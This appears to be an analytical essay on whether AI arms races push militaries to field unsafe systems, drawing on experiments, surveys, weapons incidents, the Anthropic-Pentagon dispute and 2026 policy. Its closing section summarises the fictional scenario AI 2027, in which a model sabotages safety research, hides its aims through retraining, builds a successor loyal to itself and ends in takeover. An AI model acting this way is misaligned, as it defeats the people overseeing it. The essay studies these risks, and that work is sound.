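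The payoffs were in units worth two pence each. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and if they tied, each got 50.

Winners, including those who tied, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance. A setback did not reduce the other player's earnings.

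Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They had also predicted that people's general taste for risk would matter, but it had no measurable effect.

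They added the 10% group later. It took more risks than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but 69% of its members were South African, against 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that allowed for nationality and other traits, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the averages and effect sizes agree that the 10% group took the most risks.)

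The large prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If you and your rival both always choose Safe in a nine-round game, you earn 59, which is 9 for the rounds and 50 for the tie. If you instead choose Unsafe just once, you win by half a step and earn 110.4, with a 10% chance of losing it all even in the 90% group, so your average payoff is about 99. Participants could therefore win the whole prize without going near the maximum risk. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this was an extremely decisive race.

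The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In a simple analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for this, the odds for a player who had just chosen Safe were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

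The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

Every participant also had a rival, so without a comparison group working alone, the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people take more risks. But older contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, suggest that people often gamble more when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the effect depends on the rules.

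### Support for autonomous weapons when an enemy has them

Survey experiments bear on a different part of the arms-race argument, which is whether a government could persuade people to accept a risky system by pointing to a rival. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different facts about a weapon and compare how much each group supports it.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that most opposed autonomous weapons. People with military ties were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed (Carpenter, 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*).

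Michael Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, but gave people more context. He later said that moral objections went away when people heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Carpenter (2016) criticised his approach in *How not to measure the public conscience*. She has a point if the aim is to learn what people think of these weapons in general, because extra facts can steer the answer. But a government that wants to field a weapon will supply those facts, so his method suits studying how people react to an arms race.

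A more recent poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, found a similar shift. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when the question supposed that another country was building them. Because this was a poll rather than an experiment, some of the change may come from the wording of the questions.

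Public support for autonomous weapons may depend more on whether the enemy has them than on who the enemy is. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The experiment didn't vary whether the opponent had autonomous weapons, so it doesn't contradict Horowitz. It suggests that people still consider a weapon's reliability when facing a hostile state.

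The best recent evidence from officers concerns their trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an experiment run in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. An earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), reported that officers doubted the merits of working with AI in a war against an enemy of similar strength. Their trust depended on the machine's technical features, how effective it seemed and how well it was regulated. The enemy was always a strong one, so these answers don't show whether the officers would have changed their minds if they had learned that the enemy had the same technology.

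Some officers also approve of adopting AI systems that they don't trust. Concern about an AI arms race is one of the influences on their views. This closely resembles the standing objection to the restraint claim, although approving of a system in a survey is much easier than ordering its deployment.

### From volunteers to defence ministries

The volunteers in the July experiment are a poor stand-in for a defence ministry. They were 28 on average, had two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake, made their choices alone, and would never meet anyone those choices had harmed. A ministry has lawyers, testers and rival departments, and some of these people are paid to object. It also has a reputation to protect and may have to answer for deaths. These differences could make a ministry more careful than the volunteers, unless its leaders overrule the people who object.

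Ministries also know much less about their rivals than the volunteers did. Each volunteer saw exactly what the other had just chosen, how far ahead they were and how much risk they had built up. Officials who wrongly believe a rival is being reckless may become reckless in response, and the experiment did not allow for such mistakes.

Surveys are better evidence of whether a weapon would have political support than of how officials would test and buy it. Horowitz's result suggests that voters would let a government build autonomous weapons if it could point to an enemy that already had them. But voters rarely hear about a particular weapon's test schedule, and the officials who set it may never consult them. War college officers know far more about weapons than voters do, but most of them don't decide whether new ones are approved either.

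The models are useful mainly for identifying the facts that matter, such as how decisive a small lead would be and whether a state that is behind could still win. They don't establish those facts, and their percentages aren't forecasts for the United States and China. The experiments make it plausible that people match a rival's risks, at least when those risks are visible and a narrow win brings a large reward. To learn whether defense ministries do the same, researchers could ask procurement officials how many tests they would skip on a realistic weapon, and randomly vary what the officials hear about a rival's progress. The weapons that armed forces have fielded or held back provide more direct evidence, but their rivals weren't randomly assigned, so it is harder to tell whether a rival's progress caused those decisions.

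## When militaries have fielded unsafe systems and when they have held back

If the arms-race argument predicts behavior well, armed forces should field systems they distrust when they fear a rival, and give up those systems more easily when the rival weakens. This is hard to test historically because armed forces keep many failures secret, and a weapon that an officer rejects on paper rarely makes the news. But a few cases led to detailed inquiries.

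### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar.

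British investigators, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the loss of the Tornado to several faults that coincided:

1. The aircraft was flying home to Kuwait, and the transponder that should have identified it as friendly probably wasn't working.
2. Patriot's software classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
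3. The battery was working alone because its communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't easily compare their picture with anyone else's.
4. The crew thought the missile was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew did what the US Army had taught them. According to the investigators, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it gave them more practice with generic threats than with false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when the aircraft changed course.

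The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted crews to have more control. It also noted that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

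The Army had therefore gone to war with a fault it could have known about. It still had good reason to use Patriot, which probably stopped all nine missiles. But an arms race doesn't explain the decision, since Iraq had no superior technology for the United States to match and nobody had fixed the fault in the quieter years before the war.

The second shooting happened even though crews had become more careful. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), they had started keeping their launchers on standby. Then their screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

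### Weapons that armed forces gave up

An unreliable weapon is of little use to its owner, so even a commander who cares only about winning has a reason to reject it. A well-known example is the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy carried from the early 1980s until the early 1990s. It flew to where the crew expected an enemy ship to be, and if the ship had moved, the missile searched the area with its own sensors and attacked what it found.

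At long range, the missile took about half an hour to reach the target area. In that time, a ship travelling at 30 knots could move up to 15 nautical miles in any direction, which left an area of about 700 square nautical miles where it might be. Other ships might be there too, and the crew couldn't redirect the missile. Scharre reports that officers were reluctant to use it because it might hit a merchant ship or waste an expensive missile. The Navy never fired one in combat.

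The timing of the withdrawal fits the arms-race argument as well as the restraint claim. The Soviet fleet was no longer much of a threat, and the Navy wanted Tomahawks for attacking targets on land. Once China had built a large fleet, the Navy developed a new Tomahawk to hit moving ships. Crews can send the new missile updated instructions in flight, which fixes part of the old problem.

SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, is a weaker example of a military holding back than people often suppose. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. It held back by keeping them in fixed positions and never buying them in large numbers, but it didn't withdraw them over a malfunction. The magazine Popular Mechanics reported in April 2008 that the Army had pulled them out after a gun moved without a command, then corrected the story. The robots were still in Iraq, and the unwanted movements had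 happened during earlier testing, from causes such as a loose wire. A soldier controlled the gun remotely, so SWORDS wasn't autonomous.

In 2025, Reuters reported that an unmanned boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it. In a separate accident, an unmanned boat under tow suddenly accelerated, capsizing the boat towing it and throwing the captain into the water. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million for control software, but the Navy continued the wider programme.

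Ukraine has more reason than most countries to accept an imperfect weapon, but its security service stopped using the Altius attack drone, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets, according to the Wall Street Journal. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, is also wary of relying too much on AI. He told Military Times (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026) that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

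In these cases, people rejected or limited weapons that were ineffective or endangered their own side. None of the cases shows that they would have given up a drone that usually hit its target but sometimes also hit a civilian car.

### Whether slow adoption reflects caution

In his study of autonomous drones, Steckler counts eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's adoption of AI, including technical limits, testing and oversight as well as culture, bureaucracy and a weak industrial base.

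We can tell caution from slowness by asking whether an obstacle would disappear if everyone knew the system was safe. A shortage of parts made outside China, a budget dispute or an outdated training course would remain. Testing and oversight would mostly disappear, as would the cultural resistance that comes from troops distrusting new machines. By this standard, most of the obstacles Steckler describes reflect slowness.

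The difference between obstacles that exist for safety and those that don't matters most in a crisis. Steckler expects a major war to remove barriers including slow reviews, so the safety obstacles would be among the first removed, and many of those that remained would have nothing to do with safety.

Some delays are a mixture of both. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that the American armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to clear software for their networks. Each service also decides for itself how much evidence it needs to trust an AI system. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy starts a new evaluation and doesn't have to read the Air Force's results.

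Testing the model again on turbines is sensible, because a model that works on one machine may fail on another, but ignoring the earlier results is wasteful. Courtney, a naval officer, proposes common standards of evidence, which could save time without removing a safeguard.

Commanders also have a financial reason not to hold back. Under the January 2026 strategy, budget officials review exercises and experiments that don't make meaningful use of AI, so a commander who leaves a doubtful system out of an exercise may lose some of the exercise's funding.

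### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The services run the tests, and the office approves the plans for major programmes, watches the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 government staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department said a review had found redundant work, and it expected to save more than $300 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of its budget.

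The services still do their own testing, but the cuts will probably mean that fewer problems reach anyone who has no stake in the programme. In this way, a department can become less able to detect dangers without ever deciding to accept a particular one. Nobody has publicly traced a weapon's failure to the cuts, though such a failure might take years to appear.

Steckler wants the Pentagon to accept more operational risk and discard failures quickly, but he opposes deep cuts to its testing capacity. He thinks such cuts could endanger soldiers and, as Kane and Chaudhry also warned, leave troops unwilling to rely on the systems.

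### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN that September. It rests on unnamed sources. From their account and other outlets' summaries of it, the events went as follows:

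1. An analyst in US special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
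4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

The third step may have done the most harm. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to trusting the standard format. An officer who saw a chat window might have asked for the original manifest, but a finished report gave no similar reason to check.

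Officials whom CNN didn't name stopped the boarding. They seem to have checked late, since aircraft were already in the air. A rule requiring someone to compare the report with the original intelligence before circulating it might have caught the mistake much earlier. Several American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use AI tools under different safety standards, with no common way to verify the output, according to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*.

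Many outlets repeated the story, but their articles are all based on CNN's report, so they don't corroborate it. Four sources described the planned operation, while Novosti attributes the armed boarding party and the airborne planes to two sources each. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying. It was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former official said the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

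The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one source as saying that the intelligence report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a similar mistake in 1993 did not lead to war. American intelligence wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks, inspectors in Saudi Arabia found nothing, and China protested. Analysts can therefore make this kind of mistake without AI. But the Yinhe dispute happened in peacetime and ended with an agreed inspection, whereas the 2026 plan was for armed Americans to board a ship during a war.

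AI may also make such mistakes more common. A source told CNN that this wasn't the only time a chatbot had invented something in intelligence work, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Some longer-serving officials said AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools too much.

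The case only partly supports the arms-race prediction. The Pentagon has rolled out chatbots quickly, partly for fear of falling behind China, and everyone who works with them should know that they make things up. But the chatbot influenced a military operation against a nuclear power through an analyst using an ordinary office tool, and there is no sign that anyone weighed the risk of false output and decided to allow this.

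### What is established about AI's part in the Minab strike

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials involved in it.

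These officials said an old record still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff fed this record into Maven, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though it isn't clear why. The officials thought this was relying too much on AI. Palantir, which makes the software, said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its product was at fault.

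The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nobody has established that AI independently decided to attack the school. People could also have caught the mistake. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Hegseth's cuts had reduced CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one from the team reviewed the site. It's uncertain whether a review would have saved the school.

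The strike did lead to a repair. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir had since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and that these had already caught some anomalies. But the repair came only after a disaster, and people outside the Pentagon still can't judge whether it is adequate. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold the findings until after the elections. Both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill contain provisions meant to force their release.

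### Whether lower safety thresholds weaken security

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that people who invoke an AI arms race are lowering these thresholds for military systems, and that this makes the United States less secure. An army that adopts unreliable AI to stay ahead of China may make worse decisions in a crisis and gives China more weaknesses to exploit.

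Khlaaf and Myers West's main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr lived through a real arms race and supported using the bomb against Japan, but he still proposed strict limits for nuclear power stations. He wanted the risk to any person to be at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and designers to aim for 1 in 100 million. He also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now both estimate the risks and decide which are acceptable.

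They also reject the idea that military AI is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once, which a thousand officers are unlikely to do.

Starr's limits applied to civilian reactors, but the armed forces were less careful with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept flying armed bombers on alert until 1968, and by then two more crashes had scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland. It stopped when long-range missiles had made the flights less necessary. The Cold War shows that a country in an arms race can set strict safety limits, but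 its armed forces may not follow them.

Khlaaf and Myers West's paper is mainly about who sets the standards and how, and it offers no measured case in which a lower threshold made a country less secure. The later false report about the Chinese ship is the kind of mistake they feared. But they put too much of the blame on technologists. In 2026 the defence secretary, who answers to an elected president, ranked the risk of delay above the risk of imperfect alignment.

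People who favour testing in the field can reply that a laboratory threshold may be misleading. A test range has no enemy who changes his jammers every few weeks, so a drone can pass every test and then fail at the front. Ukraine learned by using the Altius that it was unreliable. Anduril described such setbacks as a normal part of developing weapons. Soldiers also run a risk while they wait for a better weapon, and a strict threshold for the new system doesn't account for that risk.

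This reply is persuasive for cheap drones, but it works badly for systems whose failures are rare or hidden, as does Hegseth's plan to learn from feedback. The people near the target also never agreed to take part in the test.

### Which failures armed forces notice

A little arithmetic shows why frequent failures get attention and rare ones don't. If a drone fails half the time, a unit that launches five has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. By contrast, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. At that rate, an exercise with 500 friendly flights would have had only about a 2% chance of revealing the problem. (Many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher.)

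A long record without accidents is also less reassuring than it seems. A system that causes a disaster in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 uses without a disaster. They can't observe 3,000 real confrontations with Chinese ships, so much of the evidence has to come from simulations and independent checks.

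Armed forces are therefore fairly good at screening out failures that their own troops see soon and often. They tend to miss failures that are rare or delayed, or that mainly hurt other people. Patriot shot down aircraft from its own side, but so rarely that the known fault in identifying friendly aircraft had not seemed urgent. At Minab the harm was enormous and quickly became public, but it fell on Iranian children, and seven months later the Pentagon still hadn't published what went wrong.

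Officers can field an unsafe system without fearing a rival if they haven't noticed the danger, so the arms-race argument is less necessary as an explanation than its supporters and critics often assume. Competition probably matters more because it leaves less time and fewer people to look for such dangers. It can also lead a military to bring back a weapon that officers once had good reason to distrust, as the Navy's return to long-range anti-ship Tomahawks suggests, though engineers had time to improve the missile first.

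## Whether the argument extends from weapons to general-purpose AI

An army can stop buying an attack drone that keeps hitting the wrong trucks. A general-purpose model is harder to judge and to give up, because the same system may write staff reports, look for flaws in software and suggest targets. The armed forces' record with drones and targeting software is a good guide to what they will do with such models only if the decision-makers, the pressures on them and the failures they face are similar.

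### The same models for soldiers and civilians

General-purpose AI involves much the same people and pressure as AI weapons. American forces increasingly use models that companies also sell to the public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the companies' relationship with the military as intimate, based on records of contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept sued to obtain. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordering an update to Directive 3000.09 also gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so that national security staff would no longer have weaker models than the public, according to the White House text.

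Governments also treat the most capable models as strategic assets. In his memorandum, Trump aims for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and tells agencies to help companies stop others from copying their models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a US government commission on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But it adds that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

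Wide access to a model doesn't mean that the model controls much. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an unnamed official's complaint in September 2026 that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform couldn't work inside an email inbox or be used to build agents. At least for this official, military AI was less autonomous than the AI civilians could buy. The official could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

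### "Any lawful use"

An "any lawful use" contract lets the military use a model for anything the law allows and keeps the supplier from adding its own limits. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to put this language into contracts for AI services within 180 days.

The term matters when the law permits something the supplier would refuse. For example, Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, so a supplier that objects to them can't rely on the law to keep its model out of them. Pentagon officials may assure the supplier that they have no such plans, but they or their successors can change their minds, and the supplier would then have no say.

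### How Anthropic lost its place

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). US forces reportedly also used it in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

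That same month, the department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department wanted neither. If he was right, the dispute was about who would decide on such uses in future, rather than about a weapon the Pentagon planned to build.

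The talks collapsed, and the government took several measures between 27 February and 3 March. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists them:

- Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.
- They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Trump allowed six months for the change.
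- They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it had nothing to do with the military.

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that one law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the other covers "any person".

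Anthropic won the case under the narrower law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August, when she called the government's record "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of its right to free speech, and permanently blocked the broader measures.

Anthropic lost its challenge under the other law. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September, the court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible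 for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, but Anthropic can still work for other agencies. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

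### What each side feared

The Pentagon mainly worries that a model might refuse to work during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. The court thought it reasonable to fear that such a refusal could cost lives. The court did not require hostile intent on Anthropic's part, although the dissenting judge thought the law did.

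Supporters of the exclusion also say that officials, not companies, should control military operations. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but creates uncertainty if it supplies an essential system and keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know in advance what it will do.

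The evidence that Claude was dangerous is weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it.

Anthropic's reason for refusing one of the two uses is closer to the restraint claim. A company spokesman said that today's most advanced systems "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned the appeals court that the ruling would expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon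 demands.

Both sides appealed to the need for the best technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the court that excluding Anthropic could deprive the United States of advanced capabilities in its competition with China. They also thought that companies would be less willing to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon could exclude them for any safeguard it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A government can therefore fear a rival and still tolerate a cautious supplier, if the supplier's model is good enough.

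### Whether the refusal stopped anything

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from using general-purpose AI, even briefly. US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. By 10 September, Michael said, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. It had moved Maven months earlier, and he claimed that its users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. (He had an obvious reason to praise the replacements.)

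Other companies were willing to sell. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal for Grok in February and partnerships with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

It is less clear that another company agreed to what Anthropic had refused, because OpenAI has announced limits that sound much like Anthropic's. OpenAI said in July that its military contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

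The contracts might differ in ways that aren't clear from the announcement, such as who decides whether a model is "directing" a weapon or only advising the person who fires it. Michael also said Anthropic's limits were much broader than the two uses, because its terms ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons. Or the Pentagon might have punished Anthropic partly for speaking out, as Judge Lin found. The appeals court disagreed, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term.

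One company's refusal therefore seems to change only the supplier, as long as competitors sell something nearly as good. If every leading company kept the same limit, the Pentagon would find the refused use much harder to arrange. It would have to persuade one of them, use a model that anyone can download, or build its own. A company with a unique model also has more leverage. Michael told CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with.

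A company also has to be able to afford the punishment. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

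The dispute doesn't show what would happen if a company believed its model might escape control, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude to the military for most purposes. A developer with evidence that a model was dangerous in any use could withdraw it from all customers, and its competitors might take the warning more seriously because it could apply to their own models.

### The assurance rules of June 2026

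Trump signed his memorandum on 5 June, while the lawsuits were under way. He presents speed and safety as compatible. The agencies must adopt AI faster, but they must also assure that every system has four properties:

- Reliability means that it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness means that it keeps performing when circumstances change, including in conditions it wasn't intended for.
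- Steerability means that people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues the objectives they set.
- Controllability means that people can monitor what it does and correct it.

Steerability is close to alignment, and a system that nobody could correct would not be controllable, so the government has recognised in writing the risks that matter most for very capable models. But the memorandum doesn't specify how reliable or controllable a model has to be, or who may reject one that falls short. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review and the same 120 days to speed up purchases, so agencies could be buying faster before they had a common way to test what they bought.

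Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Armies understandably don't want a supplier to be able to switch off their software during a battle. But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is misbehaving, perhaps because the same model has done so for a civilian customer. If the developer needs permission to switch the model off, officials who are reluctant to lose the system can delay.

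Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal described a decisive shift from caution to speed, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complained that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz found more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, took the safeguards more seriously. He wanted Congress to write them into law and fund independent testing, so that a secretary who wants to move quickly would find them harder to ignore.

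### The decision in "AI 2027"

The strongest scenario for extending the arms-race argument to general-purpose AI is *AI 2027* (2025), a work of fiction written as a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In it, an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does most of its AI research. The company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to the model, which should make it worse at everything, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging that work.

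In AI 2027, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using an AI system called Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is alarming but circumstantial, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is about two months behind. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

In one ending, the committee keeps going. The company retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but the model has only become better at hiding its aims. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which the government and armed forces come to rely on. A few years later, AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds a safer model, and people survive.

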